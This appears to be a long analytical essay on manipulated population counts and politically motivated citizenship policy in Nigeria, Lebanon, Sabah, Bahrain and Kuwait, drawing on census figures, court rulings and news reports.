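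The two monitors describe how local politicians got around all this. When federal money arrived late, local governments fed and housed the workers dividing the country into enumeration areas. The commission had planned for 350,000 areas and got 662,180, partly because some communities thought more areas would bring them more electoral wards. Politicians pressured local census managers to hire their supporters as enumerators. During the count, officials hoarded forms and complained of shortages, and four governors sent private jets to the capital to fetch more. Afterward the states returned over a million unused forms. Police arrested one local manager for allegedly selling forms for a million naira.

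Each form in the 2006 census had room for eight people. Surveys suggested that about 5% of Nigerian households had exactly eight members, but in samples of the census returns the proportion was as high as 67% in the northern state of Katsina and 100% in some parts of Ogun, in the southwest. It seems that many enumerators just filled in every line. The commission's demographers knew about the problem and had a way to correct for it, so some of these extra people may not have reached the final total.

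Ikoba, Jolayemi and Sanni (2018), in *Nigeria's recent population censuses*, looked for padding in the first digits of the results. Under Benford's law, which fits many collections of numbers that vary widely in size, the proportion starting with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Among the populations of Nigeria's local government areas, 52% started with 1 in the 1991 census and 56% in 2006. On a standard measure of misfit, where a score above 15.5 is statistically significant, the 1991 census scored 189 and the 2006 census 388. The North-West's figures were furthest from the law in both censuses.

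The first-digit result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In 2006, half of the local government areas had between about 121,000 and 213,000 people, so a perfect count would also have produced many populations beginning with 1. The researchers reply that the populations of American counties fit the law, but American counties vary far more in size. The test also scored the 1991 census very badly, though Obono and Omoluabi thought that census fairly accurate. Filled-up forms are much better evidence of padding than first digits, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a whole neighborhood of eight-person households.

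The 2006 census recorded 75 million people in the North and 65 million in the South. PRB's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007) gives 9.4 million for Kano, the largest northern state, and 9.0 million for Lagos. Bola Tinubu, then governor of Lagos, announced that the state's own count had found 17,553,924 people, almost twice the official figure. Africapolis, a project that estimates city populations, considered the official Lagos figure reasonable, Tinubu's too high and Kano's inflated, according to Nairametrics' *Census and its import to national growth* (2020).

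### How many Nigerians are there now?

Nigeria has not held a census since 2006. allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026) reports that the government planned one for 2023, spent nearly 200 billion naira on preparations, including more than 760,000 digital devices, and then postponed it indefinitely. Only the president can proclaim a new date, and the current president, Tinubu, had not done so by June 2026. General elections are due in 2027.

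People have kept asking for a census. In July, a senator announced plans for a law requiring one every ten years (The Nigerian Observer, *NASS to push bill for fixed 10-year census cycle*, 2026). In August, a northern Christian leader asked the government to restore the question on religion (Hassan-Wuyo, *Religious population claims*, 2026). The president of Nigeria's institute of statisticians was still calling for a census in October (Obiechina, *CISON President Seeks Urgent Census, Reintroduction of Statistics in Secondary Schools*, 2026).

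Officials project the population forward from the disputed 2006 count. Dubawa's fact-check *Nigeria's population is about 242 million, not 1 billion* gives a typical current figure. The Senate president, Godswill Akpabio, complained in January 2026 that he had heard figures from 220 million to over 300 million, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Some skeptics think the true number is nearer 170 or 180 million.

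Skeptics can point to padding in the 2006 count and to the way officials have projected the population from it. Reaching 242 million takes growth of almost 2.8% a year for 20 years. The economist Yemi Kale told BusinessDay that a fixed growth rate is a problem if families are getting smaller. Kale added that surveys may overstate fertility because richer households, which have fewer children, tend to refuse to answer them.

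Satellite images also suggested that the 2006 census count was too high. The writer Feyi Fawehinmi quotes a report in *The Economist* that Africapolis found several cities, mostly in the North, with hundreds of thousands fewer people than the census had counted. But Africapolis also underestimated the populations of towns in the Niger Delta, so some of the people missing from its estimates may have been real.

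Errors of that kind can be very large. *A lot of population numbers are fake* (David Oks, 2026) describes a United Nations report that used satellite images and household surveys to put Papua New Guinea's population at about 17 million. The government, which had missed a huge number of people in remote areas, had been claiming 9.4 million. A poor country without a recent census can easily have more people than its government thinks.

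Health workers have provided some of the best recent evidence, because they need to know how many people live in each place. WorldPop's *Modelled gridded population estimates for Nigeria 2025 (version 3.0)* (2025) combines head counts from the national malaria program in 2022–23 with maps of settlements, so it depends less on the 2006 census. Registrations for free mosquito nets have mostly been higher than the official state figures where people have compared the two, which counts against the skeptics. Families have a motive to exaggerate to get more nets, but distributors usually limit the number per household and send a second team to check some of the answers.

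The 1991 census is another way to check the claims. If the 89 million people it counted had increased by 2.5% a year, there would now be about 211 million Nigerians, roughly 30 million below the current estimate. For the population to be 178 million, growth must have averaged only 2%, or the 1991 count must also have been heavily inflated. The official figure could therefore quite plausibly be tens of millions too high. An excess of 60 or 70 million is harder to believe, but nobody can rule it out without a trusted count.

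WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, is helping Nigeria's government prepare for a census. Its *Mapping Nigeria's Future* (2026) describes an 18-month project, launched in April, to build a modern database of places and settlements. The census's chief technical adviser stressed that the project would not replace the census. A good map can help officials spot an implausible figure, such as 5,000 people reported in a village with 200 houses, but someone still has to visit the village to check it.

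### Why honest counting loses

Two regions of equal size face the same temptation as the two blocs that could each gain by secretly breaking an agreement not to grow. A region gains by padding its count whether or not its rival does, and writing down 50 names is far easier than raising 50 children. A region that counts honestly while the other pads loses its claim to half the seats. Even a strong suspicion that the other will cheat is enough to make an honest count look like a serious mistake.

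Nigerian officials seem to have reasoned this way in 2006. Obono and Omoluabi think some of them hoarded forms because they were afraid their area would not get its fair share. The hoarding then caused real shortages elsewhere, which gave other officials a good reason to hoard too.

Inflating the counts may have gained the regions very little. The North had 53.2% of the population in 1991 and 53.6% in 2006, and every part of the country had grown at a similar rate. Those results are consistent with everyone counting honestly or with everyone padding by about the same amount. An official filling in the returns for one district could not tell whether the others were counting honestly, and it would have been risky to assume they were.

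One commentator, Lles Leba, suggested after the 2006 count that states should pay the federal government according to their populations, so that inflating a count would cost a state money. Obono and Omoluabi replied that states would then hide people, as Nigerians had done under colonial rule. They would prefer to return to a small professional board like the one in 1991. That would require a constitutional change, and most state legislatures would have to agree to give up their states' seats on the board.

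## Lebanon since 1932: avoiding the count and disputing citizenship

Lebanon's last full census took place in 1932, under French rule, and became the basis for dividing power among the country's religious communities. Lebanese governments have not held another, and so have avoided the arguments Nigeria had over repeated censuses that much of the country refused to believe.

Lebanon recognizes 18 of these communities. The largest are the Shia Muslims, the Sunni Muslims and the Maronites, who are Catholics with their own patriarch. Under an unwritten agreement from 1943, the year of independence, the president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Each of the main communities also has a set number of seats in parliament.

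### Who counted in 1932

In 1920, France joined Mount Lebanon, where at least two-thirds of the people were Christian, to coastal cities and farmland where most were Muslim. The enlarged country was about half Christian. Roughly a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had emigrated in the preceding decades, mostly to the Americas after the local silk industry declined. The great majority of these emigrants were Christian, so counting them as Lebanese would turn a bare Christian majority into a comfortable one.

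Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, traces how officials dealt with this. In an earlier census, in 1921, they included only the emigrants who paid taxes, which raised the Christian share from 50.8% to 53.4%. Many Muslim leaders rejected the new borders and called for a boycott. By 1930, Muslim notables were asking for a new census themselves, because they hoped it would bring them a larger share of power. It gave these results:

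| Community | Residents | Share of residents | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 227,800 | 28.7% | 123,397 |
| Sunni | 178,100 | 22.4% | 17,205 |
| Shia | 155,035 | 19.5% | 11,510 |
| Greek Orthodox | 77,312 | 9.7% | 57,031 |
| Druze | 53,334 | 6.7% | 8,750 |
| Greek Catholic | 46,709 | 5.9% | 29,627 |
| Armenian | 31,992 | 4.0% | 2,424 |
| Other Christian | 13,133 | 1.7% | 3,365 |
| Jewish and other | 9,981 | 1.3% | 1,678 |

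Lebanese politics groups the Druze, whose religion grew out of Shia Islam, with the Muslims. On that basis, Christians outnumbered Muslims by only 10,477 among residents, but by almost six to one among emigrants.

Even the Christians' small lead among residents depended on Armenian refugees. Muslim leaders objected that officials had registered these refugees as Lebanese. Without them, 50.8% of residents would have been Muslim and 47.9% Christian. The Maronite patriarch complained in turn that Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians had got onto the Lebanese register. One Muslim leader urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, and another asked to be registered as a Syrian.

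People whom the census left out could also be left without citizenship. According to The Nation's *The World's Most Dangerous Census*, applicants for citizenship still have to prove that they descend from someone in the 1932 records. A family without papers could therefore pass its exclusion on to its children. Some of the Bedouin who used to move between Lebanon and Syria were among those who remained without citizenship.

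In 1999, the political scientist Rania Maktabi wrote the best-known study of the census. She concluded that the country had a Muslim majority from the beginning, and that there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". The published figures support her second conclusion, since residents were almost evenly split between Christians and Muslims. They show a Muslim majority only if one excludes the Armenians or adds enough people without papers.

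Jaulin also disputes a legal point in Maktabi's study. Under the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, former Ottoman subjects living in Lebanon on 30 August 1924 became Lebanese, and emigrants had two years to choose Lebanese nationality. Maktabi thought the census law let emigrants get around this requirement. Jaulin replies that the law put those who had made the choice in a separate register and did not change the requirement.

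### How the count became six to five

Soon after the results came out, the French High Commissioner suspended the constitution. One reason was that Émile Eddé, a Maronite running for president, had made the demographic balance his main issue and proposed giving the mostly Muslim city of Tripoli to Syria. This would have raised the Christian share of Lebanon's population by reducing the number of Muslims.

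Charles Debbas, who stayed on as president, wanted to draw Muslim leaders into Lebanese politics. He decided that anyone who had emigrated before 30 August 1924 would have to return for good to become Lebanese. This removed most of the earlier emigrants from the count and kept the later ones. The government's figures now showed 53.3% Christians and 45.5% Muslims.

Nobody could change when they had emigrated, so this part of the rule was hard to manipulate, but politicians could still make exceptions. In 1937, the year after Eddé became president, an agreement with Turkey gave the earlier emigrants another twelve months to choose Lebanese nationality without coming home. By 1943, according to government figures, 159,573 emigrants had chosen it in one period or the other, and 88% of them were Christians.

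Ayoub Tabet, the Protestant whom the French had appointed to organize the 1943 elections, added all these people to the electorate. He gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, although the previous chamber had 22 Christians and 20 Muslims. Muslim leaders threatened a boycott. Egypt's prime minister and the French representative negotiated a split of 29 to 24, close to what the ratio would have been without the people Tabet had added. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones, or 30 to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

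Joseph Chamie's *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (1980) gives the usual explanation, that the 1932 census found a Christian majority of six to five. But the total it cites, about 793,000, covers residents only. If one applies each version of the 1932 count to the 55 seats, the results are quite different:

| People included | Christians | Muslims | Christian seats out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 396,946 | 386,469 | 27.9 |
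| Government's version, with later emigrants | 466,637 | 398,208 | 29.7 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 612,790 | 423,934 | 32.5 |

Six to five fits the government's version. The ratio was a compromise about which emigrants were Lebanese, and the negotiators had rounded it.

### Parity without a census

Lebanon never held the new census. Bechara al-Khoury, the first president after independence, kept postponing it. When a Sunni movement called for one in 1946, Pierre Gemayel, the leader of a Christian party, answered that emigrants had a right to be counted. The two sides would have had to settle that old dispute before the census could start, and whoever lost would have had little reason to go ahead. India later wrote a freeze on its parliamentary seats openly into law, whereas Lebanon's leaders just kept putting the census off.

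The ratio lasted until the Taif Agreement of 1989, which was meant to end the civil war that began in 1975. The agreement divided the seats equally between Christians and Muslims and moved some of the Maronite president's powers to the Sunni prime minister.

Equal shares of seats for Christians and Muslims no longer depend on a claim about numbers, and recent figures would not support them. In 2016, *The Economist* obtained voter lists that had appeared on an Interior Ministry website, in which Shia made up 29% of voters, Sunnis 28% and Maronites 21%. An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) gives a private research firm's estimate that the number of Christian nationals had grown by 174.5% since 1932 and the number of Muslims by 785.1%. Applied to the 1932 count including all emigrants, those increases would give about 1.7 million Christians and 3.75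 million Muslims. Christians would then be about 31% of nationals but hold half the seats.

Lebanese politicians are therefore avoiding an official result more than the facts. Rabih Haber, who runs a statistics company in Beirut, told The Nation that his company had counted every citizen, building by building, but he refused to show the figures. He thinks Lebanon would stop being Lebanon if its institutions reflected them. Maktabi thinks that people exaggerate the danger and that a census "will not make a revolution".

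She may be right, since a census would not automatically move any seats between Christians and Muslims. But it could reopen the quarrel over parity and the smaller quarrels over how each half divides its seats among its communities.

### Citizenship by decree

In June 1994, President Elias Hrawi, Prime Minister Rafic Hariri and the interior minister signed Decree 5247, which gave Lebanese citizenship to tens of thousands of people. Hourani (2011) reports in *The 1994 Naturalisation Decree* that the decree named 88,278 people and covered 157,216 when their minor children were included. The Monthly's *Suicide of Lebanon's Sects* gives a total of 202,527, a figure newspapers were using by 2006. This total probably includes spouses and children who became citizens later.

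About 42% of the new citizens were Syrian nationals, 36% were stateless and 16% were Palestinians. In 1994, some news reports said that the decree excluded Palestinians, while a Palestine Liberation Organization official put their number at 27,000, according to UNHCR's *Lebanon*. The later official figure was 25,071, most of them Shia from villages near the southern border.

The Monthly lists 118,295 Sunnis, 28,425 Shia, 7,954 Alawites and 4,337 Druze, so nearly four-fifths of the total were Muslims. Only 2,725 were Maronites.

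The overall balance changed less than the argument about it might suggest. If Lebanon had 3.5 million citizens beforehand and 40% were Christian, adding all 202,527 people would have lowered the Christian share by about one percentage point. Christians would not have lost any seats, because parity had already fixed the number of Christian seats.

### Why extra voters still mattered

The new citizens could still affect who won those seats. Only a Maronite can stand for a Maronite seat, but voters of every religion in the constituency help choose the winner. The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, found that the constituency boundaries of 1992 and 1996 let Muslim voters elect most of the Christian members, who were guaranteed half the seats in parliament under parity.

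Where people were registered therefore mattered a great deal. *Lebanese Politics of Nationality and Emigration* (Jaulin, 2006) describes how, shortly before the 1996 election, newspapers found groups of newly naturalized voters on the rolls of constituencies where they didn't live. Lebanese people called this "parachuting". It was most obvious in the Metn, the constituency of Michel Murr, the new interior minister.

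Murr set up a commission to investigate, with the power to withdraw citizenship from new citizens whose registration did not match their address. Jaulin thinks its real purpose was to keep those voters loyal to Murr. The threat of losing citizenship would have been credible, because observers at the count could often tell how an extended family had voted. The people most at risk of losing it had probably not chosen where to register.

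States that agreed to fixed weights in an AI's extrapolation base could have the same problem. A state with a permanent 10% would gain no weight from naturalizing people, but a party inside it might still naturalize its own supporters to control what the state asked for with its 10%.

### What the decree was for

The government said it was correcting an injustice to people who had lived in Lebanon for years, often since birth, without citizenship. A Shia party, the Communists and several others praised the naturalizations for ignoring religious quotas. The Maronite League, an association that campaigns for Maronite interests, said the naturalizations upset the religious balance. Nemetallah Abi Nasr, a League official who had sat on the naturalization commission, asked whether the aim was "to create a Lebanon of only one color".

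Hourani argues that the figures make it more plausible that the decree was meant partly to increase the Sunni share. In 2010, a senior official in the Future Movement, the mainly Sunni party that grew out of Hariri's political network, told Hourani that the decree had been entirely political and not a human rights project. This is the closest thing to an admission of that purpose, but it came from one anonymous official 16 years later, and "political" could mean winning votes for particular politicians as easily as strengthening Sunnis.

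The figures don't establish intent either. Many of the stateless people were Sunni Bedouin or Kurds, so even a fair decree would have added many Sunnis. The large number of Syrian nationals is harder to explain as a remedy for statelessness, and opponents said some of the new citizens didn't live in Lebanon. But the president who signed the decree was a Maronite, and Murr, who seems to have gained most from parachuting, was a Greek Orthodox Christian. There is better evidence that politicians used the new citizens to win elections than that anyone planned to change the religious balance.

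The plainest statements of demographic intent came from people who wanted to reverse the decree's effects. To restore the balance, Abi Nasr called for granting citizenship to people of Lebanese descent abroad. Murr promised a second decree, known as the "annex", for the same purpose.

### What the Council of State decided

In August 1994, the Maronite League asked the Council of State, Lebanon's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. The League argued that mass naturalization was unconstitutional, that the government had passed over the descendants of emigrants, and that making Palestinians Lebanese violated their right to return home.

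The council did not rule until 2003. According to Legal Agenda, a Lebanese legal research group, the council accepted that the League had an interest in the case because of the decree's "consequences on the domestic balances and national accord". It found many errors but did not annul anything. Saying that it would take too long to check so many files itself, the council sent them back to the Interior Ministry, without a deadline, to look for fraud and breaches of the law.

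In 2004, a ministry committee recommended withdrawing citizenship from about 1,940 people, roughly 1.2% of Hourani's total. No government acted on the recommendation for seven years. Hourani mentions speculation that no prime minister wanted to sign an order against fellow Sunnis. Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, later reported that the first withdrawals would cover only Christians. In October 2011, the president signed two decrees that took citizenship from 176 people and from relatives who had acquired it through them.

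Some of these people sued. The council ruled that the state could withdraw citizenship obtained by fraud at any time, and from the whole family. One judge, Tarek Majzoub, dissented, partly because he thought relatives who had done nothing wrong should not be punished. But in 2014 the council ruled in favor of a man of Egyptian descent who had described himself as unregistered. It held that the ministry had not proved he was an Egyptian citizen, and that naturalization was a proper way to reduce statelessness.

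Few people had their citizenship withdrawn, but tens of thousands of others lived with the risk that a later minister might reopen their cases. While the lawsuit was pending, naturalized people could not register marriages and births from before 1994. Legal Agenda argues that this made them more dependent on politicians, so the League's attempt to undo a political naturalization may well have increased politicians' power over the people naturalized.

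### Descendants abroad and the children of Lebanese mothers

Far more people of Lebanese descent live abroad than were naturalized by the 1994 decree. Jaulin cites estimates ranging from 4 million to the Maronite League's 13 million, compared with 3.7 million Lebanese residents at the time. If even a tenth of the lower estimate became citizens, they would outnumber everyone naturalized by the decree.

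Under a 1946 law, people whose ancestors never took Lebanese nationality must return to Lebanon permanently to obtain it. Governments sometimes relaxed this rule. From 1952 to 1958, another agreement with Turkey let emigrants choose Lebanese nationality from abroad.

The promised annex never appeared. In January 1997, a newspaper published a list of 2,036 South Africans of Lebanese descent who had applied for nationality, after Murr denied that such applications existed. That August, Hrawi proposed letting descendants abroad apply without returning, but ministers close to Hariri blocked it. When the annex came up again in 1998, Christian politicians opposed it too, because it would have helped only a few thousand people and they did not want to compromise while the court was still considering the 1994 decree. In 2003, Abi Nasr proposed requiring three months' residence instead of permanent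 return.

From 2015, governments issued decrees restoring nationality to people of Lebanese descent. The Monthly's *The Lebanese Constitutional Council 1993-2023* (2023) reports that only 943 people had regained it by April 2023, too few to noticeably change the balance between Christians and Muslims.

Presidents have continued to naturalize people in small groups. Michel Suleiman granted nationality to 638 people in May 2014, just before his term ended, according to The Monthly's *Lebanese seeking foreign citizenships and foreigners becoming Lebanese*. A 2018 decree covered hundreds of foreigners, including Iyad Allawi, a vice president of Iraq.

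That decree caused particular anger because Lebanese women married to foreigners could not pass citizenship to their children, as AP's *Scores naturalized in Lebanon where women still lack rights* describes. The rule comes from a 1925 decree, under which nationality passes through the father except in rare cases, and parliament does not appear to have changed it as of late 2026. A Lebanese man's foreign wife becomes Lebanese automatically, but the children of a Lebanese woman and a Syrian or Palestinian man are normally foreigners, even if they have never lived outside Lebanon.

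The rule predates the arrival of Palestinian refugees in 1948, so nobody designed it to keep them off the register, but fear of changing the religious balance may help explain why it has lasted. Jaulin found that political struggles had blocked every attempt to write a new nationality code.

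## Sabah: granting papers to create voters

In the Malaysian state of Sabah, former officials say they secretly gave immigrants citizen identity cards so that they could vote. Malaysians call the alleged scheme Project IC, for "identity card". Lebanon, by contrast, naturalized people by decree in 1994, so opponents could see what the government had done and challenge it in court.

Sabah is at the northern end of Borneo, close to the southern Philippines and next to Indonesia. In 1985, Parti Bersatu Sabah (PBS), a party that opponents described as Christian-dominated, won power there. A coalition led by the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), a Muslim party, ran the federal government. Project IC supposedly aimed to increase Sabah's Muslim population and bring down PBS.

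After years of complaints, Prime Minister Najib Razak announced a Royal Commission of Inquiry in 2012. Its five members heard 211 witnesses between January and September 2013 and delivered their report in May 2014. *What is Project IC and why is PBS bringing it up again?* (Santos, 2022) summarizes the testimony in detail.

### How an immigrant got a citizen's card

A blue identity card normally shows that its holder is a Malaysian citizen, and people used these cards to register as voters. Until April 1987, applicants in Sabah could support their application for a card with a sworn declaration that they were born there. Hassnar Ebrahim, a former district chief in the town of Sandakan, testified that he had been told to sign 500 blank declarations. Anyone who obtained one could then fill in an immigrant's name.

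Officials also issued temporary receipts that stood in for a card. Ramli Kamarudin, who ran the state's registration department from 1993 to 1995, said that Megat Junid, the deputy home minister, met him two weeks before a state election and told him to give receipts to migrants. Officials coached the migrants on how to vote and took the receipts back afterward. Ramli put the number at 200, spread over as many as ten seats. About 20 voters per seat could change the result in a very close race, but not in most others.

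Another former official, Kee Dzulkifli, described false birth certificates, about 200,000 of them, which went mostly to Muslim immigrants from the Philippines and Indonesia.

Abdul Rauf Sani, another former director, insisted that the cards were genuine but illegally issued. Inspecting a genuine card would reveal nothing wrong, so an investigator would have to check the records behind it. Unlike the people invented by the Nigerian enumerators who filled every line of a form, the people in Sabah were real, and the false information was about where they came from.

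### Who gave the orders

Hassnar said he had attended meetings, chaired by Megat Junid, about winning back constituencies from PBS. He was asked to write a paper on increasing the number of Muslim voters in those constituencies.

Several registration officials described the work. Rauf said he had sent officers to Kuala Lumpur for "special tasks" at a government house, believed to be the home of Aziz Shamsuddin, political secretary to then prime minister Mahathir Mohamad. Akob Damsah, who had run a local registration office, said he signed as many as 40,000 cards at that house. He thought he had probably issued at least 100,000 documents in all, and said recipients were told to vote for UMNO. Kee Dzulkifli said the task force he had belonged to under Rauf issued more than 100,000 cards.

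Mahathir denied knowing anything about Project IC or ordering a task force. Aziz denied taking part, and Harris Salleh, a former chief minister of Sabah, denied knowing about it. Megat Junid had died before the hearings.

### How many cards, and how many voters?

The witnesses and politicians gave very different numbers:

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 113,850 | Cards with suspect records | Witnesses citing official figures |
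| 49,000 | Holders of those cards on the electoral roll | Ong Kian Ming, an opposition politician |
| 16,699 | Receipts that the department canceled | Official figures |
| 240,331 | Suspect cards, excluding receipts | Bernard Dompok, a former federal minister |
| About 200,000 | Unqualified voters around 2014 | Chong Eng Leong, a former Sabah politician |

In *The RCIIIS was a total cop-out on the fundamental question*, Lim, then a leader of the federal opposition, quotes the commission's report on how it reached the official total. That total combines 51,300 cards based on sworn declarations with 62,550 for which the department had only photocopies or muddled records. Some people in the second group may have been genuine Sabahans whose files were lost. Dompok's figure is much higher because he counted 177,785 cards based on sworn declarations, a number he could not verify.

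Sabah had just over a million registered voters by 2014. Ong's 49,000 would be nearly 5% of them, and Chong's 200,000 nearly a fifth. The commission accepted that non-citizens were on the roll but called their exact numbers "uncertain". The officials' estimates can't simply be added together, because two people who worked on the same cards could each have counted them.

### Votes or money?

The police had investigated long before the commission. During the 1990s they detained several of the registration officials under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. Special Branch, the police intelligence service, questioned 94 suspects and concluded that everyone involved was selling documents for profit. Cards reportedly sold for between 50 and 1,400 ringgit, and one officer put total sales at about 11 million ringgit.

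The commission thought the police had stopped too early because, having found a financial motive, they "did not seem to find it necessary" to look for another. There could easily have been both a financial and a political motive. An immigrant would gladly pay for a citizen's card whether or not a politician wanted their vote, and a politician who wanted votes might not care whether his officials took money.

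Other parts of the testimony are harder to explain as a business selling papers. A seller has little reason to coach customers on how to vote, and customers who had paid for their papers would not want to return them after an election. The timing also fits a political motive. Ong said 53.9% of the suspect cardholders on the roll had registered as voters between 1990 and 2000, the decade in which UMNO entered Sabah's politics and PBS lost power.

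The commission concluded from the evidence of five witnesses that Project IC "more likely than not" existed, and that officials had acted on politicians' orders. It acknowledged that nobody had cross-examined them. The witnesses had admitted to crimes, which makes them more believable, but some may have resented the leaders under whom they were locked up. No trial had tested their story. Malay Mail (2014) reported that the commission blamed "corrupt officials" without establishing who was responsible.

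Some official statements made the finding sound much weaker. According to a separate Malay Mail report, Ali Hamsa, the government's chief secretary, said officials had issued cards and citizenship legally. He also said the government had acted against people who issued documents illegally, and cited this as proof that there had been no Project IC. Astro Awani's *RCI report* (2014) stated in its headline that the scheme did not exist. Lim accused the government of distorting the RCI's report and objected that it was keeping 5,000 pages of evidence secret.

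If the aim was to beat PBS at the polls, the scheme worked slowly at best. PBS won a snap election in 1986 and won again in 1994. It lost power soon afterward because some of its elected members defected.

### Migration without the cards

Sabah's population grew by 301% between 1970 and 2000, according to a PBS memorandum described in The Star's *RCI report* (2014). Sarawak, the neighboring Malaysian state on Borneo, grew by 106%. Malaysia as a whole grew by roughly 120%, from a little over 10 million people to about 23 million. If Sabah had grown only as fast as Sarawak, it would have had about half as many people in 2000.

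Sarawak's growth may understate how much Sabah would have grown without migration. The Kadazan-Dusun and Murut, indigenous peoples of Sabah who provided much of PBS's support, grew by 162% over the same period. At that rate, the whole state would have reached about 65% of its actual population. The remaining third or so is a rough measure of migration's contribution, including children born to migrants after they arrived.

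PBS drew attention to a 1,552% rise in the number of Malays, though the group was small to begin with. False identity cards could have recorded Filipinos or Indonesians as Malays, but people already living in Sabah could also have changed how they described themselves.

Most migrants seem to have come for work and economic opportunity, which Malaysiakini lists as the commission's main explanation for the influx. Astro Awani reports that from 1996 to 2000, 457,850 Indonesians entered Sabah and 228,366 returned, while 210,910 Filipinos entered and 199,169 returned. Arrivals exceeded departures by about 241,000, over twice the official number of suspect cards. These figures don't show how many of those who stayed had permission, or how many ever obtained a citizen's card.

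The Malaysian parliament's catalog entry for the official report, Kementerian Dalam Negeri's *Laporan Suruhanjaya Siasatan Pendatang Asing di Sabah* (2014), instead attributes the extraordinary population growth to identity cards obtained through corruption and abuse of power. Giving a card to someone who already lives in Sabah increases the number of citizens but not the population, though easy access to papers may have persuaded workers to stay and bring their families.

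Official counts of foreigners can't settle the matter. The 2020 census recorded 810,443 of them, or 23.7% of the state's population, according to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Foreigners make up only 23.7% of Sabah's 3.4 million population, says Hajiji*. The 2010 census recorded about 890,000. Someone with a false citizen's card would presumably claim citizenship to a census taker, so these totals probably miss the people Project IC helped. The number of recorded foreigners could fall because people went home or because they got cards.

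The commission warned that leaving the suspect names on the electoral roll could have serious repercussions. Removing them would also be risky. UNHCR's *Malaysia* (2014) notes that a review of documents might affect Muslim refugees from the Philippines. Little seems to have happened. Daily Express' *Government is not serious on what RCI recommended* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a member of parliament from Sabah complained that the committee overseeing the commission's recommendations had met only 13 times in more than a decade.

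### Bahrain's uncounted citizens

Bahrain's monarchy is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The opposition has long accused the government of giving citizenship to Sunni foreigners to offset the Shia majority. The Carnegie Endowment describes the "politically naturalized" as mainly members of Bedouin tribes from countries such as Saudi Arabia, Syria and Yemen. The monarchy has also relied on foreigners as soldiers and police, so it could have wanted these people for their work as well as their votes.

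Bahraini law would allow this. Applicants normally need 25 years of residence, or 15 if they are Arab, but the royal family can make exceptions for Arabs, according to RANE's *Citizenship as a Bahraini Government Tool* (2012).

Opposition activists in Bahrain claimed that at least 50,000 people had received fast-track citizenship in ten years. The National's *Protests over citizenship for Sunnis from abroad shake Bahrain* reports that the government refused to reveal the number or explain its policy. The government also doesn't publish the sizes of the Sunni and Shia populations. The activists had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody outside the government can check their estimate.

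Even if the estimate is right, the effect on the overall balance may have been modest. Bahrain had very roughly half a million citizens at the time. If 60% of them were Shia, adding 50,000 Sunnis would have reduced the Shia share to 54.5%. Ending the Shia majority would have taken 100,000. Smaller numbers could still matter in particular constituencies. Dawn's *Bahrain rally denounces passports for votes scheme* reports that several thousand people marched in Manama before one election to accuse the government of naturalizing foreigners to rig it.

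The government denied discriminating against Shia. King Hamad later said Bahrain would grant citizenship only in "very limited numbers". Arabian Business' *Bahrain to curb naturalisation of foreigners* described this as an apparent gesture to the opposition.

In August 2014 Ali Salman, the leader of Bahrain's largest opposition group, instead urged native Bahrainis, both Sunni and Shia, to have more children so that they would not become a minority, according to Global Voices' *Why Bahrain's Largest Opposition Bloc Wants People to Have More Babies* (2014). Bahraini women were then having about two children each, down from seven in 1960. Even if people had followed his advice, the children could not have voted for many years.

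Bahrain's government has also taken citizenship away. On 27 April 2026 it revoked the nationality of 69 people, including infants, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). All of them were Shia of Iranian heritage.

### Kuwait takes citizenship back

Kuwait's rulers have done this on a far larger scale, which they justify partly as correcting an old attempt to create voters. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* explains that parliament has to confirm the crown prince. Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, a member of the ruling family who wanted to be crown prince, registered many Bedouin as "citizens by origin", a class with full political rights. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, and their seats in the 50-member parliament rose from 14 to 23.

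He never became crown prince. In later decades, Bedouin politicians became the largest part of the parliamentary opposition, so the new voters' loyalty to those in power did not last.

The current emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, came to power in December 2023. The government began revoking citizenships in March 2024, and the emir dissolved parliament that May. The interior minister complained that earlier grants had involved "purchasing loyalties", according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Revokes 12,000 Citizenships in Three Months*. When a Saudi interviewer suggested that there might soon be fewer Kuwaitis, the minister replied, "Let the population be whatever it will", as long as it came from native families.

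An independent group that tracks the official gazette had counted 71,059 citizenship revocations by 15 April 2026, equal to 4.6% of Kuwaiti citizens. The government then revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people in a single announcement in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), at least 415 in October (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026), and another 33 on 6 December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). Those three announcements alone bring the total past 73,500.

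The true number is probably higher, because relatives who acquired citizenship through a named person can lose it too. New Lines Magazine quotes an anonymous Kuwaiti academic's estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 people including dependents, or 16% to 19% of citizens. Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* gives campaigners' estimates of up to 200,000. The government stopped regularly publishing totals in September 2025, so the range is hard to narrow.

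Officials say they are removing forgers and people who secretly hold a second nationality. Some of them may well be forgers, but New Lines Magazine found that most of the people affected had become citizens legally. They include 31,703 women who, over two months in the winter of 2024–25, lost the citizenship they had gained by marrying Kuwaiti men. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti, because Kuwait does not allow dual nationality. These women had nothing to do with the Bedouin registrations of the 1960s and 1970s.

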